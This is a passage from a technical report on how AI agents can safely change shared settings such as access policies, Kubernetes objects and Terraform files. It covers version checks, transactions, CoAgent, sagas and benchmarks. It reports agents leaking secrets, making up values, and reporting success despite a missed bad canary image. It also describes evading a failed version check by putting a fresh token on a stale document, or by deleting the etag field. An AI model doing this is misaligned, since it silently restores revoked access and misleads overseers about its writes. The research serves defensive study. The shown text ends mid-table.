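The model receives only its part of the data and returns a JSON Patch, which a verifier checks against the complete data. The verifier rejects the patch, leaving the data unchanged, if the patch reads or writes outside the permitted parts, comes at the wrong stage of the task, can't be applied, or would make the data break the declared rules. In the running example, the declaration could allow the agent to write only to `/members/cy`. If the model also altered bo's address, the verifier would reject the patch.

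To test the system, Bai and Cai wrote PatchBench, a set of 46 cases from finance, marketing, medicine, science, software and customer support. In 22 of them the system should accept the model's patch, and in 24 it should reject it. Many are about secrets, such as a customer's personal details that the model might copy into a public field. GPT-5-mini and the much weaker Mistral 7B attempted every case ten times under six conditions, for a total of 5,520 runs. In a separate test without a model, the researchers submitted nine hostile patches that tried to copy, move or test hidden values:

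| What the model sees | Checks on the patch | Runs with a leak, GPT-5-mini | Runs with a leak, Mistral 7B | Hostile patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | None | 31.5% | 23.9% | 9 of 9 |
| Everything | Output format | 25.9% | 19.6% | 9 of 9 |
| Everything | Stage and places written | 28.3% | 19.6% | 8 of 9 |
| Only its part | Valid patch | 0.7% | 0% | 9 of 9 |
| Everything | All | 27.6% | 19.6% | 0 of 9 |
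| Only its part (PatchOptic) | All | 0.2% | 0% | 0 of 9 |

Restricting what the model saw prevented nearly all leaks but did not stop the hostile patches, which the full checks did. The checks could not replace the restriction, because a verifier can detect that a patch copies from a forbidden place, but not that the model has typed out a secret it read earlier.

Hiding data didn't make GPT-5-mini's accepted work worse. A judge, also GPT-5-mini, scored its content 0.927 with PatchOptic and 0.925 with no restrictions. GPT-5-mini also used about 12% fewer tokens with PatchOptic. The weaker model sometimes did worse with a restricted view, mostly because it left things out.

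The checks also eliminated patches that wrote to the wrong place or came at the wrong stage. Without them, the system accepted about nine such patches from Mistral and three from GPT-5-mini per round of 46 cases. The drop to zero follows almost by definition, since the verifier checks for these violations. But PatchOptic blocked only 3 of the 24 Mistral attempts it should have rejected, compared with 6 for the same checks with everything visible. When the model couldn't see a secret, it often made up a value, which the verifier accepted because it was in a permitted place.

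PatchBench used patches in all six conditions, so it can't show how much safer patches are than complete rewrites. That comparison matters because a model may not write patches unless its tools require them. In DELEGATE-52, models often rewrote whole files when they could have edited them with code. PatchBench's categories also don't include two agents changing the same data at once.

### Decisions that rest on something the patch leaves out

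Suppose that Cy is a contractor, and the company allows contractors to have access only while their supervisor has it too. Dee supervises Cy. The server stores members as keys, and both writers send patches that change a single entry:

| Time | Agent | Process that revokes dee | Members on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reads the policy and finds dee, so cy may join | | ana, bo, dee |
| 10:01 | | Finds no contractors who depend on dee | ana, bo, dee |
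| 10:02 | | Removes dee | ana, bo |
| 10:05 | Adds cy | | ana, bo, cy |

Neither patch erases the other's change, and nobody retyped anything. But Cy now has access without a supervisor, which couldn't have happened if one writer had finished before the other began. If the process had gone first, the agent would have found no entry for dee and refused. If the agent had gone first, the process would have found cy and dealt with that account too. The agent's decision depended on dee's entry, but its patch mentioned only cy's.

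Bai and Cai give a rule that detects such conflicts. Two steps can safely run in either order if they write to separate parts and neither reads anything the other writes. Here the writes are separate, but the agent read dee's entry and the process changed it, so the two steps don't count as independent under the rule. The rule also treats adding or removing a list item as a write to the whole list, because positions can shift. If the members were in a list, it would therefore reject even the simple case of adding cy and removing dee.

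With JSON Patch, the agent can include the entry its decision depends on:

```json
[
  {"op": "test", "path": "/members/dee", "value": true},
  {"op": "add", "path": "/members/cy", "value": true}
]
```

At 10:05 the test fails, and Cy doesn't get access. But this works only if the agent recognizes which facts its decision depends on and those facts are in the same document. A patch to the access policy can't, for example, test a personnel record on another server.

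It also doesn't protect the process if the agent writes first. The process would have to test that no contractor depends on dee, but `test` compares existing values and can't confirm that a key is absent. At best, the process can compare the entire set of members with the one it read earlier, but then the patch would fail after any change to the membership, even a harmless one.

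## How does a version check stop an agent from overwriting newer settings?

A version check makes a write depend on the whole setting, so the agent doesn't have to work out which entries its decision relied on. The server gives every state of the setting a version, such as a number that rises with each change. The agent receives the version when it reads the setting and sends it back with its write. If anybody has changed any part of the setting in the meantime, the server rejects the write and leaves the setting as it is. Programmers call this operation compare-and-set:

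```
compare_and_set(expected_version, new_value):
    if current_version == expected_version:
        store new_value under a new version
        return "accepted"
    return "rejected"
```

The server has to run these lines as a single step, so that no other write can come between the comparison and the change.

Unlike a lock, a version check doesn't make other agents wait while a model generates text, and a crashed agent leaves no lock for others to clear. However, an agent may have to repeat its work if the check fails.

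### ETags and If-Match

On the web, the version is an ETag (short for entity tag), a string that the server returns with each read. The agent sends it back in a header called If-Match. Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022), in *RFC 9110*, set out the current rules. For the access policy, the two requests could look like this:

```
GET /policy                    returns ana, bo, dee and the ETag "7"
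PUT /policy, If-Match: "7"     takes effect only if the ETag is still "7"
```

If the policy has moved on, the server answers the second request with status 412, "Precondition Failed", and doesn't carry it out.

A version check works only if the server supports it. According to the standard, a server "MUST evaluate" an If-Match condition before it acts on the request, but Thomson (2025) confirmed on the standard's mailing list that this applies only to servers that choose to handle If-Match. In the same discussion, Strauss pointed out that some servers don't generate an ETag at all. A server that ignores If-Match carries out the write and reports success, so the reply doesn't show whether a check took place. A developer can find out by sending a write to a test setting with a made-up tag, which will succeed if the server isn't checking.

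An agent can also send a condition that doesn't work as intended. According to http.dev's *If-Match* page, an asterisk in place of the tag only requires that the setting exists, so the write goes through even if the setting has changed. A tag can also belong to a different form of the same setting. Jurkovikj notes that a service may offer one object as a web page, as JSON and as editable text, each with its own ETag. An agent that reads the web page and writes through the JSON interface could then have its write rejected even though nobody has changed the setting.

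### Google Cloud and Kubernetes

Google Cloud puts the token inside the access policy, in a field named `etag`. If the etag in a write doesn't match the current policy's, the server returns status 409 with an instruction to "retry the whole read-modify-write". This is useful to an agent because the error message goes straight into the model's context.

If a write omits the version token, the server skips the check and the existing policy is "overwritten blindly", as Google Cloud puts it. An agent can easily cause this by accident, for instance with a script that keeps only the list of role grants and builds a new document around it. Google Cloud's *Deployments* reference says that callers who use conditional grants must include the token, but the server accepts the write without it. Mistyping the token is safer than omitting it, because a wrong token makes the write fail.

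Kubernetes calls its token `resourceVersion` and also rejects updates with an outdated one, returning status 409. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the client is responsible for supplying the token and retrying after a conflict. If an update has no token, Kubernetes still accepts it for many built-in object types, including the ConfigMaps that hold programs' settings, and overwrites whatever is there. Custom types, which users add to Kubernetes, require the token. besthub.dev describes an Alibaba Cloud customer who got an error about the missing `resourceVersion` when trying to update a custom object.

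| Interface | Reply to an outdated token | Effect of leaving the token out |
|---|---|---|
| Web service with ETags | 412 | Depends on the service |
| Google Cloud access policy | 409 | Overwrites the policy |
| Kubernetes, many built-in types | 409 | Overwrites the object |
| Kubernetes, custom types | 409 | Error |

API guidelines differ on whether a server should accept a write that has no version check. The *concurrency control* page from GIG Cymru, the Welsh health service, requires servers to reject a write without an If-Match header, using status 428. Infusionsoft's guidelines normally allow such a write, so the last write replaces any earlier one.

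If the token is optional, an agent that sends it avoids overwriting other writers' changes, but they can still overwrite the agent's. For example, if the process that revokes dee writes back an old copy without a token, it can still erase cy. Only a server that requires the token protects every writer's changes. For some of the settings described earlier, including cron tables and Amazon's bucket policies, the usual write operation doesn't accept a token.

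### From rejection to success

Here is the running example with a version check. The agent again spends five minutes between reading the policy and writing it:

| Time | Request | Result | Members on the server | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agent reads the policy | Receives version 7 | ana, bo, dee | 7 |
| 10:02 | Process removes dee | Accepted | ana, bo | 8 |
| 10:05 | Agent sends ana, bo, dee, cy for version 7 | Rejected | ana, bo | 8 |
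| 10:06 | Agent reads the policy again | Receives version 8 | ana, bo | 8 |
| 10:07 | Agent adds cy to the new copy and sends ana, bo, cy for version 8 | Accepted | ana, bo, cy | 9 |

The version check preserves both changes. It also makes it safe to resend a request after a lost reply. Suppose the server accepts the write at 10:07 but the agent never receives the confirmation. If the agent resends the request, the server rejects it because the policy is now at version 9. The agent then rereads the policy, finds cy there and stops.

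An agent that makes several edits in a row also has to update its version token after each write. Its first write creates a new version, so a second write with the original token fails even if nobody else has changed the policy. Gardener's *kubernetes clients* guide recommends that programs continue from the object the server returns after each write, which contains the new version.

The version check doesn't examine the new document, so the server also accepts any entries that the model mistyped while copying the list.

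### The new token with the old document

After the rejection at 10:05, the agent's context contains a finished document with four names and an error message about its version. It may be tempted to repair only the version:

1. The agent reads the policy again and takes the new version number, 8.
2. It puts this number on its old document, which lists ana, bo, dee and cy.
3. The server compares 8 with 8 and accepts the write.

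Dee has access again, as if there had been no check. The version number showed that the agent had received the current policy, but not that it had based its new document on that policy. Deleting the `etag` field from a Google Cloud policy would also make the error disappear and restore Dee's access.

To avoid overwriting newer settings, the agent has to discard the old document, keep only the intended change, "add cy", and apply it to the policy it has just read. Sending the old document with the old token is pointless but harmless because, according to http.dev, it fails every time.

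### What the retries cost

An attempt succeeds if nobody else writes between the agent's read and its write. With other writes arriving at random at rate *r* and a gap of length *T*, the chance of this is exp(−*rT*), as before. If every attempt has the same chance, independently of the others, the expected number of attempts is:

E = 1 / exp(−*rT*) = exp(*rT*)

If there are twelve other writes an hour and five minutes pass between the agent's read and its write, *rT* is 1, and the agent needs about 2.7 attempts on average. It discovers a collision only when it tries to write, so each failed attempt takes the full five minutes.

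| Other writes per hour | Expected attempts with a five-minute gap | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 5 minutes |
| 12 | 2.7 | 14 minutes |
| 30 | 12 | 1 hour |
| 60 | 148 | 12 hours |

The last row shows why a slow agent can't rely on retries alone when other writers change a setting often. Each rejection means another write succeeded, so the other writers make progress while the agent keeps starting over. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the problem is worse for large objects.

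The formula overestimates the number of attempts if a retry is quicker than the first attempt. A retry can be quicker here because the agent doesn't need to look up Cy's address again. If each retry takes only 30 seconds between reading and writing, the average at twelve writes an hour falls from 2.7 attempts to 1.7.

Google Cloud recommends exponential backoff, which means waiting longer after each failure so that competing writers don't keep colliding. The agent should wait before it reads the policy again, because waiting between the read and the write would give other writers more time to change the policy.

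The better solution is to take the model out of the loop. The model decides once that cy should be a member, and ordinary code does the rest:

```
repeat up to 10 times:
    policy, version = read()
    if cy is already a member: stop
    add cy to policy
    if write(policy, only_if=version) is accepted: stop
report failure
```

The sample program in Google Cloud's *Optimistic Concurrency Control (OCC)* guide reads the policy, adds the member only if absent, and writes the result with the token from that read. The companion guide, *Optimistic Concurrency Control (OCC) Loop for IAM*, puts these steps in a loop with a limit on retries. If the read and write together take 0.05 seconds, then at twelve writes an hour about one edit in 6,000 collides with another write. The code also can't send the old document by mistake, because it builds a new one on every pass.

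Retrying this way is safe only if the decision still holds after the policy changes. Suppose again that Cy is a contractor who may have access only while Dee, the supervisor, has it. If dee is removed before the first write, the version check rejects that write, but the loop above then reads the new policy and adds cy anyway. The code would have to check for dee on each pass and return the question to the model if dee is missing.

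### S-Bus

In that example, the supervisor's entry is in the same document as the change. An agent often relies on other documents as well, and the policy's ETag stays the same when one of those changes. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) presents a server that extends the check to everything an agent has fetched from it.

S-Bus stores texts, each with a name and a version, and agents read and write them through web requests. Whenever an agent fetches a text, the server logs the text's name and version. When the agent later writes, the server briefly blocks all other writes and compares every version in the agent's log with the current one. If any of those texts has changed, the server rejects the write with status 409.

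In Khan's example, four agents work on a bug in Django. One agent reads a shared description of the database, which specifies PostgreSQL, and begins a script to convert the data. Another agent then changes the description to SQLite. Nobody else has edited the script, so an ordinary ETag check would let the first agent save it, even though it targets the wrong database. S-Bus rejects the script because its log shows that the agent read a description that has since changed. The agent doesn't have to declare what it relied on, which JSON Patch's `test` operation would require.

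Khan reports that when four agents wrote to one shared text without checks, all 20 trials produced silent overwrites. The paper mentions this only briefly and doesn't describe the set-up in detail. Other experiments, mostly with OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, compared results with and without the checks:

| Experiment | Measure | With checks | Without checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents write to one text in each of ten steps | Contributions kept per trial | 40 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
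| Four agents plan parts of a data system | Accepted writes after an outdated read | 0 of 638 | 590 of 639 |
| Each agent writes its own text | Coherent results | 300 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| All agents write one text | Contradictory results | 90 of 90 | 77 of 90 |

The result in the first row follows from the design, as Khan acknowledges. Without checks, only one of four simultaneous writes can survive each step, whereas with them the agents retry until all four succeed. The experiment confirms that the software works as intended. The median trial was also slower with checks, taking 131 seconds instead of 38.

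The second row better shows how often agents work from outdated information. Each agent planned one part of the system, such as storage or monitoring, and read the plans for all four. Without checks, 92% of writes were made after at least one of those plans had changed since the agent read it. With checks, the server rejected about 15 writes per trial and accepted about 16, so an agent needed roughly two attempts for each successful write. The four agents always worked at the same time, so conflicts were far more common than they would be for a policy that changes once an hour. Khan didn't measure whether the outdated writes made the plans worse.

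Agents often had to retry when many of them wrote to the same text. The server rejected 68% of attempts with four agents and 87% with sixteen. At the 87% rate, an agent needs 22 attempts for a 95% chance of success. S-Bus allows five by default, which would be enough only about half the time. Khan also tried having a model merge conflicting texts instead of rejecting one. Over 45 conflicts, merging took almost twice as long as rejecting and retrying, and running the same merge twice gave substantially different wording in two-thirds of cases.

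Servers built on established databases can provide the same protection as S-Bus. Khan built one on PostgreSQL and another on Redis, then tested both alongside S-Bus under heavy load. The three servers rejected 427,308 of 472,750 writes and never accepted an outdated one. The advantage of S-Bus is that it compiles the list of reads automatically.

#### What the log can't show

The log records what an agent fetched, which may differ from what the model used. Across 8,400 steps, only 26.1% of the references to stored texts were to texts the agent had fetched in the same step. For the rest, the model relied on its context. The log also keeps earlier reads, so it covers much more over a whole session. In a later run, it contained 99.8% of the texts that agents reported using, but such reports are unreliable. In a related test, a human annotator found that about half of the reported texts hadn't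 been needed.

Khan also tested a version of the mistake of pairing a new token with an old document. A program watched the model's output for mentions of stored texts and fetched those texts again, which brought the log up to date. But the program kept what the model had already written from the old information. All 20 trials ended with corrupted results, the same as without checks.

#### When keeping every change makes things worse

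The last row of the table is a negative result for S-Bus. Four agents wrote to one shared text, such as a plan for rebalancing an investment portfolio. With checks, all 90 of the final texts contradicted themselves, compared with 85.6% without checks. One agent would set the share of equities at 65% and the next at 60%, and the checks preserved more of these competing contributions. GPT-4o mini judged the texts, and nobody has compared its judgments on this task with people's. Khan recommends that agents take turns when they all write to one text.

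When each agent had its own text, every result was coherent with or without checks. These experiments therefore show that version checks prevent outdated writes, but not that they improve the finished work. Preventing outdated writes is still valuable for an access policy, because the revocation of dee has to survive regardless of how well the rest of the document reads.

A version check doesn't resolve conflicting instructions. If one agent is told to remove dee and another to keep dee until Friday, each can read the latest policy, make its change and pass the check. The outcome then depends on which agent writes last.

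## What do transactions add when a change spans several settings?

Two agents can cause damage together without writing to the same setting, and a version check on each setting won't catch it. Lyu and colleagues recorded such a case on a live Kubernetes cluster. A Kubernetes deployment specifies how many copies of a program to run and which image (a packaged version of the software) to use. A faulty update had put a bad image on three deployments, `geo`, `profile` and `reservation`.

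Agent A had to find every affected deployment and restore the good image. Agent B had to prepare a canary release of `geo`, an extra deployment that would later receive a small share of the live traffic. B was supposed to copy whatever image `geo` was running.

| Seconds | Agent A | Agent B | Deployments with the bad image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | geo, profile, reservation |
| Before 4.5 | Lists the deployments and finds three to repair | | geo, profile, reservation |
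| 4.5 | | Reads the image of `geo` | geo, profile, reservation |
| 6.1 | | Creates `geo-canary` with that image | geo, profile, reservation, geo-canary |
| 8.2 | Repairs the three it found | | geo-canary |

Both agents reported success. Agent A saw the canary in a final check but judged that it wasn't part of the incident. The canary had no running copies yet, so it triggered no alarm, and the bad image would have gone into service at the next release.

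This result isn't serializable. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the good image. If B had gone first, A would have found four deployments to repair.

A version check would have accepted every write, because nobody else had changed the three deployments A repaired, and the canary was new. Even S-Bus's check of everything an agent has fetched could miss the problem, because `geo` hadn't changed yet when B wrote, and the canary didn't exist when A looked, so it couldn't be in A's log. The list of deployments had changed, so a check has to treat the list itself as something A read. Database researchers call an entry that appears this way a phantom.

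A transaction is a group of reads and writes that takes effect completely or not at all, without interference from others. Some configuration systems have offered transactions for many years.

### NETCONF and the confirmed commit

NETCONF is a protocol for configuring routers and other network devices. Enns (2011), in *NETCONF Protocol*, describes a running configuration, which the device is using, and an optional candidate, a full copy that clients can edit without affecting the device. An agent that has to change who may connect to a router would proceed like this:

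1. **Lock** both configurations. The device then rejects changes from everybody else, including people who type commands. It releases the locks when the agent's session ends, so a crash leaves no stale lock.
2. **Save** a copy of the running configuration.
3. **Edit** the candidate. By default, the device merges an edit into the existing settings. The `remove` operation does nothing if the entry is already gone, so it is safe to repeat.
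4. **Validate** the candidate. The device checks at least the syntax, and may also find references to settings that don't exist.
5. **Commit** provisionally. If the device can't apply all the changes, the running configuration stays as it was.
6. **Test** whether the router still works as intended.
7. **Confirm** with a second commit, and release the locks.

The provisional commit in step 5 is called a confirmed commit. If the second commit doesn't arrive before the timeout, which is ten minutes by default, the device restores the old configuration. It also does this if it restarts or if the agent's session ends early, although the agent can ask for the change to outlast the session.

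Automatic rollback is useful for an agent that may cut off its own access. If the agent adds a rule that blocks the network it connects from, it can't send a correction, and somebody may have to go to the device. With a confirmed commit, the device recovers without receiving any message. This also helps if the agent crashes or runs out of its usage quota halfway through.

A script that sends both commits without a test in between removes the protection. The test should open a new connection, since an existing one may survive a rule that blocks new ones. If the model needs more than ten minutes, it can send another provisional commit, which restarts the timer.

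A rollback can cause a lost update. Suppose an agent commits provisionally at 10:00 without a lock, another process revokes a user's access at 10:02, and the agent's connection fails at 10:05. The device then rolls back to its configuration from before 10:00, which restores the user's access. Enns therefore strongly recommends locking a shared configuration before editing it.

Locks also matter because several clients may share one candidate. Enns warns that if nobody has locked the running configuration, a client could commit a half-finished access list and leave the device insecure or unreachable. The IETF's draft standard *NETCONF Private Candidates* (2024) gives each client its own candidate to address the risk that one client unwittingly commits another's changes.

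When a change covers several devices, Enns recommends locking all of them, running the steps in parallel, and restoring every device if one fails. This makes a partial change less likely, but a failure during the final commits can still leave only some devices changed. Enns considers complete transactions across devices "prohibitively expensive".

### Conditions on several settings in etcd

A NETCONF lock keeps other writers waiting while the agent works. etcd, the database in which Kubernetes normally stores its objects, avoids this by accepting a whole transaction as a single request, which its documentation describes as an if/then/else statement. The conditions can refer to several keys and test whether a key exists, what its value is, or which version it has. The server evaluates all the conditions and carries out the matching instructions in one step.

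With these conditions, etcd can fully solve the problem of the contractor who may have access only while a supervisor does, which a patch could not. Suppose etcd stores each member under a separate key, and `dependents/dee` holds the names of the contractors Dee supervises:

```
Agent:    IF    members/dee exists
          AND   dependents/dee does not exist
          THEN  write members/cy
                write dependents/dee = "cy"

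Process:  IF    dependents/dee does not exist
          THEN  delete members/dee
          ELSE  read dependents/dee
```

If the process goes first, it removes dee and the agent's request fails. If the agent goes first, the process detects that cy depends on dee and can then remove both. Neither order leaves Cy with access but no supervisor.

No model has to generate text between the comparison and the write, so the transaction takes milliseconds. But the agent or its software has to list every condition, and all the data has to be in the same database. Recording the version of every key the agent reads, much as S-Bus does, still wouldn't detect the canary. One remedy is a counter that goes up whenever somebody creates or deletes a deployment. A would read the counter along with the list, and its repair would fail if the counter had changed.

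### Why locking and retrying are expensive for agents

Databases can also protect a longer transaction, in which a program reads some data, works out what to do and then writes. They mostly use one of two methods:

- **Two-phase locking** makes a transaction lock everything it reads or writes, and hold the locks until it finishes. Several transactions can share a lock for reading, but a lock for writing excludes everyone else.
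- **Optimistic concurrency control** lets transactions run without locks, and keeps their writes in a private buffer. When a transaction finishes, the database checks whether anything it read has changed. If not, the writes take effect, and otherwise the transaction starts over. A version check with retries applies the same idea to a single setting.

Both methods give serializable results, but they were designed for transactions that take milliseconds. If an agent locks the access policy for five minutes, the process that revokes dee has to wait. The two can also deadlock if both hold a shared lock for reading and then try to write. Each waits for the other, and the system has to cancel one.

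Agents also tend to read far more than they need, for example by searching a whole code repository or listing every object in a cluster. If an agent reads *k* settings, and others change each one at an average rate *r*, the chance that none has changed after time *T* is exp(−*krT*). With one change an hour to each setting and a five-minute task, the chance is 92% for one setting but only 1.6% for fifty, so an agent that reads fifty settings under optimistic control would almost always have to start over.

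Lyu and colleagues also point out that agents often work on live systems. An agent debugging a cluster has to see the effect of one change before choosing the next, so its writes can't wait in a buffer. Locking has a similar problem, because cancelling a deadlocked agent means reversing writes that have already taken effect. A database can reverse changes to its own rows, but not a call to another company's service.

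To compare the methods, Lyu and colleagues ran the canary case under each of them, along with CoAgent, their own system. They gave the locking method a way to reverse writes:

| Method | Time | Image on the canary | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Good | No overlap |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Bad | Neither agent noticed the conflict |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Good | The agents deadlocked, and B started over |
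| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | Good | B discarded about 32 seconds of work |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Good | B changed only the canary's image |

### How CoAgent works

A language model can often determine whether a change to something it has read affects its task, whereas a database can't determine this for a transaction. CoAgent therefore informs an agent of a conflict instead of blocking the agent or discarding its work, and leaves the model to repair whatever the change affects.

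CoAgent gives each agent a rank at launch. The final result should be the same as if the agents had run one after another in that order. Writes take effect immediately, and CoAgent sorts out any conflicts afterwards:

- **An agent reads something that a later-ranked agent has already changed.** CoAgent gives it the value from before that change, from a saved copy if possible.
- **An agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read.** CoAgent adds a message with the new value to the later agent's context. The model decides whether its plan depended on the old value and, if so, corrects the affected actions.
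- **An agent writes to something that a later-ranked agent has already written.** CoAgent undoes the later agent's write, applies the earlier agent's, and then reapplies the one it undid. It doesn't consult a model for this.

In the canary case, A came first in the order. When A repaired `geo`, CoAgent notified B. B read the image again, concluded that only the canary's image was wrong, and replaced it with one command. B's repair came 6.4 seconds after A's write, compared with about 29 seconds under optimistic control.

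Messages go only from earlier-ranked agents to later-ranked ones, because otherwise two agents could keep correcting each other forever. Suppose one agent has to set *x* to half of *y*, and another has to set *y* to half of *x*. Each write makes the other agent's result out of date. With a fixed order, the first agent sets *x*, the second sets *y* to half of the new *x*, and both stop.

#### Whole replacement is still a problem

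The last of the three rules has an exception for whole replacements, which Lyu and colleagues call "blind writes". Suppose the agent that adds cy ranks first, but the process has already removed dee. If the process sent an instruction to remove dee from whatever list was there, CoAgent puts dee back, adds cy and removes dee again. Both changes survive, although Dee briefly regains access.

If the process replaced the whole list instead, CoAgent never applies the agent's write to the live policy, because the process would have overwritten that write if the two had run in order. Cy then gets access only if the process is also an agent that receives CoAgent's message and corrects its list.

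### Results on ten workloads

Yang and colleagues only discuss the trade-offs between these methods, but Lyu and colleagues measured them. They took five tasks from a simulated office and five from a live Kubernetes cluster, and for each one wrote a conflicting task for a second agent. A run passed if its result matched what the two tasks would produce one after the other, in either order. They ran each pair of tasks ten times per method, using DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model.

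| Method | Speed | Tokens | Correctness and conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 1 | 1 | Most reliable |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | About 1 | 13% of runs passed |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | Well above 1 | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 restarts per run |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | About 5% below one after the other |

CoAgent got most of the speedup available from running two agents at once. Compared with running one agent after the other, locking was barely faster, and optimistic control was slower and used nearly twice the tokens.

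Lyu and colleagues chose tasks that were bound to conflict, so the 13% doesn't show how often uncoordinated agents fail in ordinary use. When conflicts are rare, optimistic control seldom has to restart, so its disadvantage should mostly disappear. Taking turns was the cheapest and most reliable method, and for an access policy that changes a few times a day, the time saved by running agents in parallel may not matter.

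### What CoAgent's guarantee depends on

Lyu and colleagues prove that CoAgent's results are serializable, but the proof assumes that a notified model correctly judges what a change affects. In five of the 100 runs, the model received the message but misjudged whether it mattered. If that rate held, an agent would have a 64% chance of making at least one such mistake in twenty conflicts. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but a version check doesn't depend on the model's judgement, which is a reason to keep one on settings that control access.

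The proof also assumes that every change goes through CoAgent's tools. If a script or an administrator using a web console revokes dee directly, the change triggers no message. CoAgent therefore has the same weakness as an advisory file lock, which works only if every program checks it.

Each tool has to declare what it reads and writes, which an ordinary command line doesn't do. In a separate test, Lyu and colleagues had a second agent build such tools on demand while a worker agent handled 71 cluster tasks one at a time. This produced a library of 25 tools, and the worker solved 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with only a command line. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain to the tools showing the worker what to look for, so the improvement isn't evidence about conflicts.

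### Undoing a change without erasing someone else's

CoAgent relies on compensation, which means registering an action in advance that can undo a write. The idea comes from the saga, a pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced in 1987 for transactions too long to hold locks. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply it to groups of agents. They pair each step *T* with a compensating step *C*. If the fourth step fails, the system undoes the completed ones in reverse order:

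*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *T*₄ fails, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁

Unlike a full transaction, a saga lets other agents see its intermediate results. If the first step adds cy and a later one fails, another agent may already have given Cy access to more files. Chang and Geng tested their system on planning problems, such as coordinating travel and cooking for a family dinner, so their results don't show how well it would protect live settings.

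A badly chosen compensation can also erase other people's changes. The simplest way to undo an edit is to save the old document and write it back, but this replaces the whole document again. If a process has removed dee since the agent added cy, restoring the old policy removes cy but also brings back dee. The compensation for "add cy" should be "remove cy". Even that is wrong if cy was already a member, so the tool has to record whether its first write changed anything.

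The tool also needs to know whether the original write took effect, which is unclear if the server's reply was lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office and cloud tasks, once normally and once with a server that carried out a request but whose reply never arrived. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When a reply was lost in a task they could otherwise do, they recovered only 46.7% of the time.

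Simply repeating the request duplicated an action, such as a payment, in 53% of runs. A log kept by the agent hardly helped, because the agent couldn't tell from it whether the server had acted. A unique key on each request worked, but only with servers that used it to recognize repeats. The main study used two small Llama models from 2024, though Sah and colleagues found the same gap with newer commercial models.

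### Actions that nobody can undo

Compensation can't undo a sent email. CoAgent does not run an irreversible action like this until every earlier-ranked agent has finished. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) carries out reversible actions immediately but holds an email until the whole transaction succeeds, and meanwhile tells the agent that the message is queued.

They tested this with tasks that failed partway through, for instance because of a timeout, so that a confirmation email should never have gone out:

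| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and repeating the calls | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly labelled | 300 |

Two older methods also sent none, but needed more code for each tool. The last row shows how much depends on the labels developers give to actions. Atomix also can't send two emails as a single step, so if the second fails after the first has gone out, it can only report what happened. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that no software above the tools can fix this, because the receiving services would have to support a shared commit.

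Access grants are harder to classify than emails. An agent can remove Cy from a policy, but if Cy has already read a confidential file, the agent can't undo that. It would be safer to treat a grant like an email and hold it until the rest of the task has succeeded. Delaying a revocation would be less safe, because Dee would keep access for longer.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) goes further and forbids actions that have no undo. Its agents repair Kubernetes clusters, and the system replaces some destructive actions with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. Before each attempt, an agent records the cluster's state. It then runs up to 20 commands and checks whether the cluster's health score, which combines alerts, broken service guarantees and failed machines, has worsened. If it has, the system undoes the commands in reverse order.

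STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents on two benchmarks. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to STRATUS's ability to try something, undo it and try again. Most evidence for such methods comes from tests rather than real operations, according to the survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026).

STRATUS has no concurrency control. It lets only one of its own agents write at a time and assumes nobody else is changing the cluster. Its health score also covers only problems the monitoring detects. No alert fires for a canary with a bad image and no running copies, or for a policy that restores dee's access, so STRATUS would keep both changes.

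## Is infrastructure as code a safer way for agents to change settings?

With infrastructure as code, an agent edits a text file that describes how the settings should be, and a tool works out how to get there. The description is called the desired state. Each time the tool runs, it goes through the same cycle:

1. Read the desired state from the file.
2. Look up the actual settings.
3. List the differences.
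4. Make the changes that remove those differences.

If nothing differs, the tool changes nothing. The most popular such tool is HashiCorp's Terraform. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) gives its market share as 62%.

### Idempotence doesn't protect other writers

Infrastructure tools are supposed to be idempotent, or safe to repeat. For an operation *f* that turns settings *x* into new settings, this means:

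*f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

Replacing a whole value is idempotent, but it can still undo another writer's change. If *f* sets the members to ana, bo, dee and cy, and another process's operation *g* removes dee, then *f*(*g*(*x*)) contains dee again. So idempotence makes an operation safe to retry when nothing else has changed, but it doesn't guarantee that the operation will preserve other writers' changes.

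Researchers have tested infrastructure code for idempotence for over a decade. *Where Are The Gaps?* (2018), a survey of the field, lists a 2013 paper on the subject by Hummer, Rosenberg and others. Testing is necessary because a script can contain steps that aren't idempotent, such as appending a line to a file. *Rehearsal* (2015) presents a checker for Puppet, a tool that configures machines. The checker first makes sure that the order in which Puppet carries out the steps can't affect the result. It then checks that running the whole description once is equivalent to running it twice, without accounting for changes anyone else makes between the two runs.

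### Three ways to declare Cy's access

Terraform calls each thing it manages a resource. Google's extension for Terraform has three resources for granting access to a project, and they differ in how much of the policy they control. This one controls all the members of a single role:

```
resource "google_project_iam_binding" "viewers" {
  project = "example-project"
  role    = "roles/storage.objectViewer"
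  members = [
    "user:ana@example.com",
    "user:bo@example.com",
    "user:dee@example.com",
    "user:cy@example.com",
  ]
}
```

Suppose the agent has just added the last name. Meanwhile, three changes have bypassed Terraform. The other process has revoked dee, and an administrator has used Google's web console to give eve the same role and fay a different one. What happens when the agent applies its file depends on the resource:

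| Resource | What the file declares | Dee | Eve | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `google_project_iam_policy` | The project's whole policy | Regains access | Loses access | Loses the other role |
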